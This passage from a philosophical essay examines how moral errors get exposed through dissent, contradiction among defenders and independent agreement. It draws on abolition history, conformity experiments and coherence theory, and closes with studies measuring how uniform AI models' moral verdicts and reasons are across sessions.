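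A slave could want to escape without thinking slavery wrong, however, and a man who ran away might later buy slaves of his own. Epictetus, a philosopher born into slavery in the first century AD, describes a slave who longs for freedom, gets it, and then misses being fed and clothed by someone else. Tales of Times Forgotten infers from this and other sources that most ancient slaves wanted freedom for themselves but did not generally wish to abolish slavery. One former slave's lecture is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since a free pupil wrote it down and it was mainly about how little outward success has to do with freedom.

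Direct testimony from ancient slaves is extremely rare. Benn's *Two Perspectives on Slavery* shows part of a letter that a slave in Athens scratched on a lead tablet in the fourth century BC. He begs his mother to find him a better place because the whippings are killing him. He gives no opinion about slavery in general, and a man in his position had little reason to.

Athens and Rome held so many slaves that some of them probably thought slavery was unjust, so step 2 is probably true of ancient slavery, even for the centuries from which no criticism survives. But those dissenters could only help to expose the error if somebody learned what they thought, and their masters had good reason to prevent that. Some practices also have victims who can't dissent because they can't form moral opinions. If eating meat is a moral error, the animals are victims of this kind.

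### Errors that nobody questioned

If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting a practice, independently of everyone else, the chance that a town of 10,000 has no dissenters is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Even very rare dissent should therefore appear in any large society.

The people of one society don't form their opinions independently, though, because they share priests, laws and schoolbooks. Suppose half of all moral errors attract dissent from one person in 500, and the other half attract none because nobody raised in that society can imagine doing things differently. Dissent still averages one person in 1,000, but half the errors have no dissenters, however large the society is.

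History can't easily settle which picture is closer to the truth. People today know that slavery was wrong because somebody questioned it and eventually won. If everyone has always accepted some other terrible practice, it still looks normal, and no historian will list it as a past error. Nearly every error on such a list will therefore have had dissenters, whether or not step 2 is true.

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day societies are probably making grave moral errors without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. He says that almost every past society committed at least one, and that many of the people involved sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans, who crucified people and kept slaves, congratulated themselves on giving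 up human sacrifice. Williams argues that since hundreds of generations have wrongly believed their values were right, it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to be correct. He adds that a generation free of serious moral errors would probably have been raised by people who had very few, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

Williams's other argument doesn't rely on history. Suppose someone is 95% confident that legal abortion is not a catastrophe, 95% confident that the number of people in American prisons is not a catastrophe, and so on for fifteen independent questions. The chance of being right about all fifteen is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. This figure assumes the questions are independent, as the arithmetic of dissent did. If all fifteen opinions rested on one shared assumption, the chance of being right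 about all of them could be close to 95%. But he points out that some of the possible errors exclude each other, since a country can't punish criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen excluded each other, the chance of avoiding every one would be only 25%.

Neither argument shows that any error lacks dissenters. Most of the practices Williams lists already have vocal critics, and some have critics on both sides. For example, some people think abortion is like murder, while others think pressing women to continue accidental pregnancies does them a grave wrong. Almost every practice has critics, including the harmless ones, so the existence of critics can't be enough to expose an error.

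Williams also allows for a catastrophe that "nobody has even raised yet". As an example that his readers have probably never considered, he suggests that each human brain may contain a second consciousness, in one hemisphere, that takes orders from the first. The United States would then contain 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help. The example is hard to take seriously, which is partly the point. But any such example stops being an error that nobody has raised once someone writes about it. So researchers can find dissenters against a particular error, but they can't establish that every error has had them.

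### Anderson on argument and resistance

Even a correct dissenter may achieve nothing alone. Williams imagines a philosopher who knows that people should protect conscious beings, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who can design a net that doesn't harm them. No dolphin benefits until the three combine what they know and convince the fishermen or their regulators.

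Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, looks at the American abolitionists and concludes that the usual methods of moral philosophy did little to correct the bias of people who defended slavery. Under the golden rule, people should treat others as they would want to be treated, and a slaveholder could answer that if he were a slave he would want a kind master. A critic could turn the tables, much as Lincoln did in his note about A and B, by asking the slaveholder to imagine himself enslaved. The slaveholder could answer that he was white and the comparison was absurd. Reflective equilibrium means adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together, but people who began with racist and authoritarian premises could make slavery fit. Many white abolitionists shared some of those premises.

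Her explanation is that power over other people corrupts moral reasoning. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* quotes her as writing that power "makes people morally blind", and later criticises her account. Power could mislead even opponents of slavery. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment philosopher, thought that women should have equal rights immediately but that most slaves should wait decades for their freedom. He imagined that slaves would form mobs and take revenge if France freed them at once, and that during the delay their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

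Anderson thinks that correcting this kind of bias takes contention, meaning boycotts, escapes, mass protests and other action that stops powerful people from carrying on as usual, and that the oppressed themselves have to take part. Masters who can enforce their wishes don't need to listen to anyone's reasons. Resistance also gives them new information. For example, slaves who freed themselves or fought in wars were evidence against the claim that slaves were unfit for freedom. She compares contention to the double-blind trials that protect medical researchers from wishful thinking. Such trials make a conclusion more reliable but don't guarantee that it is true.

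Her argument is mostly about persuading slavery's defenders. An argument that failed to persuade a planter could still have given a northern farmer or a foreign visitor, who had less to lose, good reason to doubt that slavery was justified. American slaveholders gave way because they lost a war, not because of argument or contention, and many white Southerners then used new arguments to defend white supremacy.

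A single country is also a narrow basis for a general theory of moral progress. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) discusses Haiti and Jamaica as well as the United States, and how freed people's disputes over their working conditions shaped what others understood by freedom. But all three are cases of Atlantic slavery, and the three countries abolished it within about seventy years of each other.

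Britain is the most awkward case for her. Tam looks at the twenty years between 1787, when campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade, and 1807, when Parliament outlawed it. Most of the people who led the campaign, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote influential books against slavery but were a small minority of the movement. Slaves in the colonies rebelled, but slaves had rebelled throughout history, so Tam doubts that rebellion explains why the breakthrough came when it did. Brown, who wrote a book on that question, gives much of the credit to circumstances, and in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he points to the American Revolution and its aftermath.

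Tam also claims that the British public already knew slavery was wrong. Defenders of the trade avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy. On her account, people went along with the trade because everyone around them did, and the abolitionists succeeded by turning it into a matter of national honour. Her claim about what the public knew is less convincing than her point about who took part, because she also writes that the public had regarded the trade as a necessary evil. People who think a practice is cruel but necessary still accept it, so in the terms of step 2 they still gave the mistaken verdict.

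It is hard to tell whether people who stayed silent about a moral error shared it, as the case of John Newton shows. Newton captained slave ships and later campaigned against the trade, but his public record does little to show when he changed his mind. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture in which Anderson uses him as her opening example. She describes him as a religious man who had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind earlier and kept quiet until 1788, when he published a pamphlet describing what he had seen.

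Reforms that protect children and animals are a simpler problem for Anderson. Many countries have laws against cruelty to both, and neither group won those laws by resisting. If moral progress required the victims to resist, the laws could not exist. Anderson could reply that other people contended on the victims' behalf, but that would concede that the oppressed need not take part themselves.

Contention does not favour people who are right. The Southern states also refused to carry on as usual when they seceded to protect slavery. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) accepts that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and says that how to distinguish those that lead to moral learning from those that don't is an open question in her work.

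### What one dissenter does to a group

If Tam is right about Britain, many people privately disapproved of the slave trade while publicly going along with it. Psychologists have reproduced that situation with a much easier question. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which a student heard several other people say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and then had to answer too. The others were actors, who on some trials all gave the same wrong answer. Students almost never made a mistake when they judged the lines alone, but they gave the wrong answer on about a third of the trials where the actors did.

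Asch then had one of the actors answer correctly. With this ally, students made the wrong choice only about a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group, even though the ally was dissenting on instructions. In another version, the lone dissenter chose a line even further from the right length than the majority's. Themantic Education's *Key Study* reports that conformity still fell to 9%. But when an ally gave correct answers for six trials and then joined the majority, conformity went back up to about a third.

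In *Social Support and Conformity* (1971), Vernon Allen and John Levine tested how much an ally's competence matters. They gave some participants an ally whose very thick glasses and obviously poor eyesight made him an unreliable judge of anything visual. He still reduced conformity, though by less than an ally who could see well. Having an ally therefore helped partly because participants were no longer the only ones to disagree, and partly because someone credible agreed with them.

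These results apply to moral errors only when people have unspoken doubts. Asch's students could see the right answer, and an ally made it easier to say it aloud. A citizen who sincerely thinks slavery is natural has no such doubt to express. If Tam is right about what the British public already believed in 1787, one outspoken critic could have made a large difference there. But Gregory's congregation may have listened to him and found nothing in their own experience to support what he said.

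## What contradiction and agreement among defenders show about the truth

Another claim in Step 3 is that contradiction among an error's defenders helps to expose it, whether or not anyone dissents. Defenders of debtors' prisons who contradict each other about debtors' money can't all be right about it, but the listener wants to know whether the prisons are wrong, which is a different question.

### What follows from incompatible premises

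If several defences of a verdict have premises that exclude each other, at most one defence has premises that are all true. This doesn't show whether the verdict is true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and one of the defences may still be sound.

Moral philosophers condemn murder on incompatible grounds. Kantians say murder is wrong whatever the consequences, because it treats a person as a mere means. Utilitarians say only consequences for well-being matter, and murder destroys happiness and spreads fear. Divine command theorists say murder is wrong because God forbids it. At most one of these can be the full explanation, yet hardly anyone concludes that murder might be acceptable.

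Incompatible defences can even make a verdict safer. Suppose someone gives each of the three theories a 30% chance of being true. No two can be true together, so the chance that one of them is true is 90%. Murder is wrong under all three, so she can be at least 90% confident that it is wrong. If she had heard only one of the theories, repeated three times, it would have supported only 30% confidence. The same calculation could have reassured a reader in Charleston about slavery if he gave Thornwell and Nott a 40% chance each. His mistake would have been to take his theories from people who had already accepted slavery, so that none of them condemned it.

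Some contradictions also disappear on closer inspection. If some debtors hide money and others have none, a defender could use one argument for the first group and the other for the second. He would then have to say which debtors belong in which group, and his opponents could check his answer.

When defenders contradict each other, a listener has a reason to trust them less. If two equally large camps confidently contradict each other about a premise, at least half of these people are wrong about it. Their confidence is then a poor guide to whether they are right about the premise, and perhaps about the verdict too. A listener who hears only one camp doesn't get this warning.

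### Signs of rationalization

Contradiction among defenders matters more if they would have held their verdict whatever the arguments were. One sign of this is that the reasons came after the verdict. A lender who calls for debtors' prisons and only then looks for figures on hidden money did not get his opinion from the figures. But finding reasons late is normal for true beliefs too. People thought murder was wrong long before Kant wrote his moral philosophy, and mathematicians often believe a theorem for years before anyone proves it.

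Defenders look more suspicious if they replace each reason as soon as someone refutes it, as Lincoln's imaginary opponent did. This can also be innocent, since people with several good reasons usually mention one at a time. A doctor who turns out to be wrong about one harm of smoking can properly point to another, but she should become a little less sure that smoking is harmful, at least until she has checked the other evidence. Someone whose confidence never drops, no matter how many of his reasons fail, meets Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test for rationalization.

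A defender's reasons may also change with his interests. A man might defend debtors' prisons while he is a lender and call them unjust once he goes bankrupt, although nothing else has changed. This sign distinguishes the case for slavery from the case against murder better than the other two do. Slaveholders gained from slavery at the expense of slaves, whereas nearly everyone gains from a ban on murder, including murderers, who want protection from other murderers. But having an interest in a conclusion does not show that it is wrong, since slaves had a strong interest in the correct conclusion that slavery was unjust.

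An example with invented numbers shows how much one of these signs can raise the probability of error. Suppose that 20 out of 100 widely held moral verdicts are wrong, and that defenders replace refuted reasons for 60% of the wrong verdicts and 30% of the right ones. They will then do so for 12 wrong verdicts and 24 right ones. When a listener sees defenders replace a refuted reason, the probability that the verdict is wrong rises from 20% to 12/36, or one third, so the verdict is still more likely to be right than wrong.

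If the signs were independent, a second sign of the same strength would raise the probability to one half, and a third sign would raise it to two thirds. But they usually aren't independent. A man who wants to keep his slaves will look for reasons after he has made up his mind and replace any that fail. Both habits come from the same wish, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence against him. For the same reason, a listener who hears a thousand slaveholders switch arguments hasn't found a thousand separate pieces of evidence against slavery.

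Human defenders keep to their reasons for 8 of the 20 wrong verdicts and 56 of the 80 right ones, so a listener who sees no switching should lower the probability of error from 20% to 8/64, or 12.5%. But if the defender is an AI model that gives the same reason in every session, whether its verdict is right or wrong, its consistency is no evidence either way, and the probability should stay at 20%. A listener who judges the model by the standards that work for people will therefore trust its verdict too much.

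### Susanna and the elders

People have long tested testimony by looking for contradictions. In the biblical story of Susanna (U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops, *Daniel, Chapter 13*), two elders who serve as judges hide in a rich man's garden to watch his wife, Susanna, bathe. They threaten to accuse her of adultery unless she has sex with them. She refuses and screams. The next day they testify that they saw her having sex with a young man, who escaped because he was too strong for them to hold. The assembly believes them because of their position and condemns her to death.

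Daniel, still a boy, objects that nobody has investigated. He has the elders separated and asks each which tree the couple were under. One says a mastic and the other an oak. According to the bishops' notes, a mastic is a small tree, so the two men could hardly have confused it with an oak. The assembly puts them to death and lets Susanna go.

The elders had agreed on the verdict and on the story that supported it. They contradicted each other only when Daniel asked about something they had not prepared. According to *The Civil Litigator*, the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore reported that Daniel's method became a powerful argument in English courts, and that people trying to prove their innocence liked to cite it. American federal courts still have a rule that keeps witnesses from hearing one another. The official notes to that rule, in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), describe the practice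 as a way to discourage and expose "fabrication, inaccuracy, and collusion".

The contradiction proves that at least one elder was wrong about the tree. It doesn't strictly prove that Susanna was innocent, because honest witnesses sometimes misremember trees. But it is good evidence of her innocence, because honest witnesses would probably have agreed and unprepared liars probably wouldn't. If honest pairs name the same tree 90% of the time and unprepared liars 20% of the time, disagreement is eight times as likely from liars (80% against 10%), and agreement would have been 4.5 times as likely from honest men (90% against 20%).

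If both elders had memorised one story that included the tree, they would have agreed every time. Agreement would then be slightly more likely from liars than from honest men (100% against 90%), so Daniel would have learned almost nothing from it. He could have kept asking questions until he reached a detail the story left out, such as what the young man was wearing. Two liars would have had to make up their answers separately, and the answers would probably have differed.

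This last method is less promising with two copies of an AI model. If Daniel asks them a question neither has prepared for, both will work out an answer from the same weights and may well give the same one. Separating them is more like questioning one forgetful elder twice. He may contradict himself, especially if he is making things up as he goes, but if he is consistently mistaken, he will only repeat the mistake. Daniel would do better to inspect the garden or find another witness.

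### Why agreement has to be independent

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 how agreement can make a story credible even if none of the people telling it is very reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the passage. Lewis imagines unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for several to choose the same one, which he compares to drawing the only white marble from a large collection several times in a row. The best explanation of the agreement is therefore that the story is true.

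By this reasoning, agreement on something specific is more striking than agreement on something vague. Two liars picking one of twenty trees at random will match one time in twenty, while two people guessing whether debtors' prisons are permissible will match half the time. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, distinguishes how far witnesses agree from how striking their agreement is. If two witnesses say that Steve committed a robbery, and two others say that Steve, Martin or David did, both pairs agree completely, but the first pair's agreement is more striking.

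The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring this by dividing the probability that both statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If each man starts with a 10% chance of being the robber, the witnesses who name Steve score 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1), or 10, and the others score 0.3/(0.3 × 0.3), or about 3.3.

If a thousand people separately concluded that lenders would stop lending to the poor without debtors' prisons, a listener should take their agreement seriously because the claim is quite specific. A thousand copies of one model might also agree on a claim that specific. But Lewis's argument depends on ruling out coincidence, and the copies' identical weights would explain their agreement without any coincidence.

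Philosophers usually call witnesses independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's. If A is the claim and E1 and E2 are two reports of it, then P(E2 | E1, A) = P(E2 | A), and the same holds if A is false. Independent reports may still tend to agree, because the truth influences all of them. The definition excludes any other link between the witnesses, such as a shared script.

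Agreement among independent witnesses doesn't support a claim if their individual reports have no credibility. Lewis thought each report needed at least a little, but Laurence BonJour later argued that enough agreement could establish a claim even if no single report had any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a proof by Olsson that Lewis was right, on the usual definition of independence. A witness with no credibility is just as likely to make a claim when it is false as when it is true, so his report doesn't change the odds. Adding more independent reports of this kind doesn't change them either.

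Michael Huemer published a similar argument in 1997 but later thought it was mistaken, because he doubted that its formulas matched what people mean by independence or by worthless testimony. Most philosophers who work on the question have kept the usual definition.

In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe coherence as a property that makes us more confident in a set of claims, other things being equal, when the claims come from independent and partially reliable sources. In 2003 they proved that, even then, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more likely to be true. For some pairs of sets, which one is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are, so whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result in a different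 way. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that the more coherent set is still usually the more probable one.

Those results concern claims from several sources, whereas a single author can make a story as coherent as he likes. Olsson points out that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality and still be untrue. Adding a claim can also make a story more coherent but less likely. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. But all three claims together can't be more probable than the first two unless there is new evidence that Tweety is a penguin, such as a report from someone who has seen it. Similarly, a fluent defender of debtors' prisons who invents a fact to connect two awkward premises makes his argument more coherent without making it more likely to be true.

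Contradiction is easier to interpret than agreement, because claims that contradict each other can't all be true, whoever makes them. Step 3 is therefore right to treat contradiction as useful. But the support for a coherent defence doesn't grow in proportion to how often it is repeated.

Independence also helps to explain why the incompatible defences of murder's wrongness are less worrying than the incompatible defences of slavery. If Kantians, utilitarians and divine command theorists had each worked out from their own principles that murder is wrong, they would be like witnesses who disagree about the tree but all saw the couple. In practice they all learned this as children, so their agreement is far from independent. But people with opposed interests, in societies that had little contact, have also condemned murder. Thornwell and Nott lived in the same slave society and wanted to preserve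 it, which is enough to explain why both defended slavery.

### Ten witnesses and ten copies

Suppose ten witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. Each witness is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and a listener who hears one witness say yes multiplies the odds of yes by it. If the witnesses are independent and all ten say yes, the combined ratio is (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. A listener who started at even odds should now be about 99.98% sure that the answer is yes.

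If the ten witnesses are perfect copies, the last nine will repeat whatever the first one said. The ratio stays at 2.3, and the listener should be only 70% sure. Anyone who mistakes the copies for independent witnesses will estimate the chance of error as about 1 in 4,800 when it is 3 in 10.

Independent witnesses would also disagree sometimes. If ten witnesses are each right 70% of the time and the right answer is yes, all ten say yes only about 3% of the time, and on average three say no. With a seven to three split, the likelihood ratio falls to about 30, which still favours yes quite strongly. A listener who knows how accurate the witnesses are should therefore be more surprised by unanimity the more witnesses there are, and if a thousand agree, they almost certainly share a source.

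Most groups are somewhere between perfect independence and perfect copying. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Suppose the judges score how wrong a practice is, and a listener takes the average. The average of n judges is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

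n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from comparing variances, which measure how widely errors are spread. If one judge's error has variance V, the average error of n independent judges has variance V/n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because shared errors don't cancel out. The effective number is the size of the independent group whose average error has the same variance.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
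|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1.25 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand judges are worth about 1.25 independent ones, and a million are worth no more. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the group is. Even a correlation of 0.05, which most people would call weak, limits a group of any size to the value of 20 judges. Anyone who wants more independent opinions has to find judges whose errors are less alike, since adding more of the same kind soon stops helping. (How strongly the errors of real AI models are correlated is a matter for measurement, which comes later.)

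The formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the listener gives each judge equal weight. It also assumes that the judges' errors average out to zero over many questions. If every judge in a slave society scores slavery too leniently, their average will be too lenient, and the formula doesn't count that shared bias as a loss of precision.

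The formula applies to averages and can badly mislead someone who uses it to interpret unanimous verdicts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten witnesses in the earlier example are repeating a single witness, and a 95% chance that they are independent. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.05, so they count in the table as 6.9 independent witnesses. A unanimous yes from that many would have a likelihood ratio of about 345, but the true ratio is only about 4.1.

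A small suspicion of collusion removes most of the value of unanimous testimony. Ten independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong only about six times in a million. If they are unanimous and wrong, copying is by far the most likely explanation, even though it was unlikely to begin with. The same suspicion weakens a seven-to-three split much less, because perfect copies could not have disagreed.

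### Whether listeners discount a repeated source

According to these calculations, listeners should give little extra weight to a repeated source. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, but not with moral verdicts.

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, asked students to estimate how many homeowners in New Jersey wanted to preserve open land. The students read comments from an invented focus group. Those who read one favourable comment from a man named Jim put support at 57% on average. Those who read three comments from three different people put it at 72%, and those who read the same three comments, all from Jim, put it at 66%. Most of them remembered how many people had spoken, and the pattern was the same among those who did.

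Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues found that one person speaking three times had on average 90% of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare the estimates rather than the increases in them. In the New Jersey study, three people added 15 percentage points to the estimate and Jim's repetition added 9, about 60% as much.

Knowing a group's views kept people from mistaking one member's repetition for wider support, but not for long. In one experiment, students read that a member of an invented Belgian party wanted a more moderate abortion policy. They estimated support within the party at 43% if he made the point once and 63% if he made it three times. When the speaker was a Republican, repetition made no significant difference, presumably because the students already knew where Republicans stood. In another experiment, Princeton students read a fellow student's argument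 for opening professional schools, an unpopular idea on campus. Repetition again made no significant difference when they estimated student opinion immediately. But when they first spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article, those who had seen the argument three times gave higher estimates of support. Weaver and colleagues think the opinion still felt familiar after the students had forgotten why.

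Those experiments measured how popular people thought an opinion was, whereas *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) measured whether people believed the opinion. Its 240 participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The other two groups read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts in one of these groups and the same expert in the other.

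People who read articles citing four experts were 15 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than people who read one article on each side. Those whose articles cited one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance, even though participants were good at recognising which experts the articles had cited.

It can be reasonable to trust an expert whom four journalists cite, since they may have checked that she knows her subject. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with essays by students, who had no expertise and had followed instructions to cite their sources. The results were almost the same, with increases of 12 and 11 points. This reason for trust applies even less to copies of a model, because a copy doesn't compare several models and choose the best one to agree with.

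In a further experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or all cited the same one. Half chose different sources. Among these people, four articles citing one expert still raised confidence by 14 points, compared with 20 points for four articles citing four experts. The difference was again not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 79 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

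People did discount repetition when the articles were about whether a bear had been on a school campus. Four students who each reported on the bear raised confidence by 23 points, while four articles citing one student raised it by only 4. Those four articles clearly rested on one student's observation. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when nobody can check a claim by looking. If so, people should treat repetition on moral questions more as they did for the economy than as they did for the bear.

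In later experiments, people were more sensitive to independence than this suggests, at least after many repetitions. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people up to ten invented social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. One group saw a different expert in each post, and the other saw the same expert every time. After four favourable posts, confidence had risen by similar amounts in both groups. It then levelled off in the group that saw the same expert but kept rising in the other. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which used posts against the crops.

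People who kept seeing one expert stopped becoming more confident, but they kept the confidence they had gained from the first few repetitions rather than discounting it. Individuals also differ. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a related study of mock posts in which people as a group trusted independent experts slightly more, but only 23% of participants consistently did so.

In all these experiments, every post or article named its source, so people could see that the source was the same. Someone who reads the same argument for debtors' prisons from a bank's assistant, a newspaper's chatbot and a colleague's memo may have no way of knowing that one model wrote all three.

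## Whether copies of one AI model give the same moral reasons

According to Step 4, copies of one model share a single coherent justification and no copy dissents. An ideal test would put one moral question to a model in thousands of separate sessions and compare its arguments with those of thousands of people. The studies so far cover parts of this test. Some count how often verdicts agree, some count the values that answers mention, and others measure how similar the wording is. Many also compare or pool different models, which gives only indirect evidence about copies of one model.

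### Verdicts in repeated sessions

The closest test of whether copies give the same moral reasons is *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026). Pourdavood took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. Pourdavood chose the questions, on topics such as abortion, military rule and income equality, because countries disagree about them most. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, was set to its maximum. Even so, Claude gave the same answer all five times to 40 of the 47 questions it answered more than once. On five of the other seven, one answer differed from the rest by one point. Claude's answers varied most on how justifiable divorce is, which it rated 10 out of 10 twice and 7 three times.

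On 31 of the 47 questions, Claude's answers fell outside the range of average answers from the 90 countries in the comparison. This can happen even when individual people share Claude's views, because a national average reaches the end of a scale only if everyone in the country chooses it. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10. The highest national average was 9.02, so some people in that country must also have answered 10. No country was as unanimous about these views as Claude's five runs were.

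*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) used larger samples. Himmelreich asked four OpenAI models about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one. When he asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, the answer was "yes" in 99 of 100 sessions with GPT-4o, 97 with o3, and all 100 with GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. But GPT-4o-mini's answer was also "yes" in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so at least some of its unanimity did not reflect a moral judgment about the case.

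Even a hundred sessions can easily miss a verdict that a model gives once in a hundred, so neither study could confirm the literal claim that no copy dissents. Other evidence contradicts it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each dilemma three times with identical prompts, choosing from five verdicts, such as that the narrator was at fault or that nobody was. The share of dilemmas on which a model's three verdicts were not all the same ranged from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. The temperature was fairly low, which should have made disagreement rarer.

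### The values and principles that answers cite

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared the reasons that people and models gave. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, along with 51,776 judgments that users had posted with written explanations. Because models train on a great deal of Reddit, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell the dilemmas in a more neutral form and discarded any that still sounded like forum posts. They then asked ten models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given. Using software, they found 3,783 different expressions of values in the explanations. With help from a model and five human annotators, they reduced these to 60 values, such as honesty, compassion and justice.

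The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, so most of the models' mentions were of values that people also mention often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Russo and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the values cited for each dilemma. On their scale, entropy is 0 if every explanation cites the same value and 1 if all the values are equally common. The average was 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people, and the gap was wider for dilemmas that divided people. This gap is smaller than the one between 81.6% and 35.2%. One likely reason is that people cite different values for different dilemmas, which adds to their variety overall but not on any one dilemma.

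These figures pool ten models, but pooling can't have made the models look narrower than they are. If ten values make up 81.6% of the pooled mentions, each model's own ten most frequent values must make up at least that share on average. The human figures are harder to generalize from, because people who judge strangers on Reddit are not a cross-section of any society. They also come from many people, and a single Reddit user who explained 50,000 verdicts would probably repeat a few values too. Many people are still the right comparison for step 4, because the argument concerns what happens when one model's justifications replace those of many people.

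Two justifications can cite the same value but make different arguments, just as Ann and Ben in the earlier example could share a premise and still disagree about debtors' prisons. The study therefore shows that models have a narrower moral vocabulary, but not how many different arguments they make with it.

It also compared the models' verdicts with those of people on Reddit. The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the share of GPT models' judgments that found the behaviour acceptable differed from people's share by about 34 percentage points. Even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time, so they showed little of the disagreement found among people in these cases.

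*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI models agreed with each other only slightly more than people did about what was wrong, but much more about why. Five people and several models judged 500 short scenarios, with three of the people judging each one. Pairs of models from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for pairs of people. When the people and models thought an everyday action was wrong, they also chose reasons from a list of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. The overlap between two lists of reasons, meaning the number of principles on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.687 for the models and 0.420 for the people.

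These were different models, so copies of one model would presumably overlap even more. Five people from one part of Europe are a small sample, and a more varied group might have overlapped less.

In one scenario, a driver who is asked whether they should pay at a toll booth says no, because they stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse, so a study that recorded only verdicts would have found complete agreement. But two of the three people said the theft was irrelevant to whether the driver should pay, while every model classified the excuse as morally wrong.

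Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models to judge a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. They compared the models' ratings with people's ratings from an earlier study. Both the models and people judged the physician more favorably for reporting the fraud. But people also rated the whistleblower 0.66 points higher than the silent physician, on a six-point scale, for wanting to harm a colleague. The models' ratings of this motive changed by between −0.38 and +0.49 points. Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help others, whereas people on average did not. The models' answers therefore left out much of the suspicion that someone might use to argue against the whistleblower.

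This study also provides some evidence about copies, because each model answered 200 times for each version of the story, playing people of different ages and genders. In two of the four versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same overall score in every session for how much the physician acted out of duty.

### What a moral stage measures

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed that moral reasoning develops through six stages, from avoiding punishment at stage 1 to applying universal principles at stage 6. Most adults reason mainly at stage 4, which appeals to law and social order. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas and had another model assign each answer a stage. Eighty-six percent of the answers were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for people.

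The stages also hardly changed from one dilemma to the next. The average stage was 5.61 for the trolley problem and 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food. Kasat and colleagues report an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for every model. This statistic measures how closely scores agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They conclude that models give "logically indistinguishable responses" to different moral problems.

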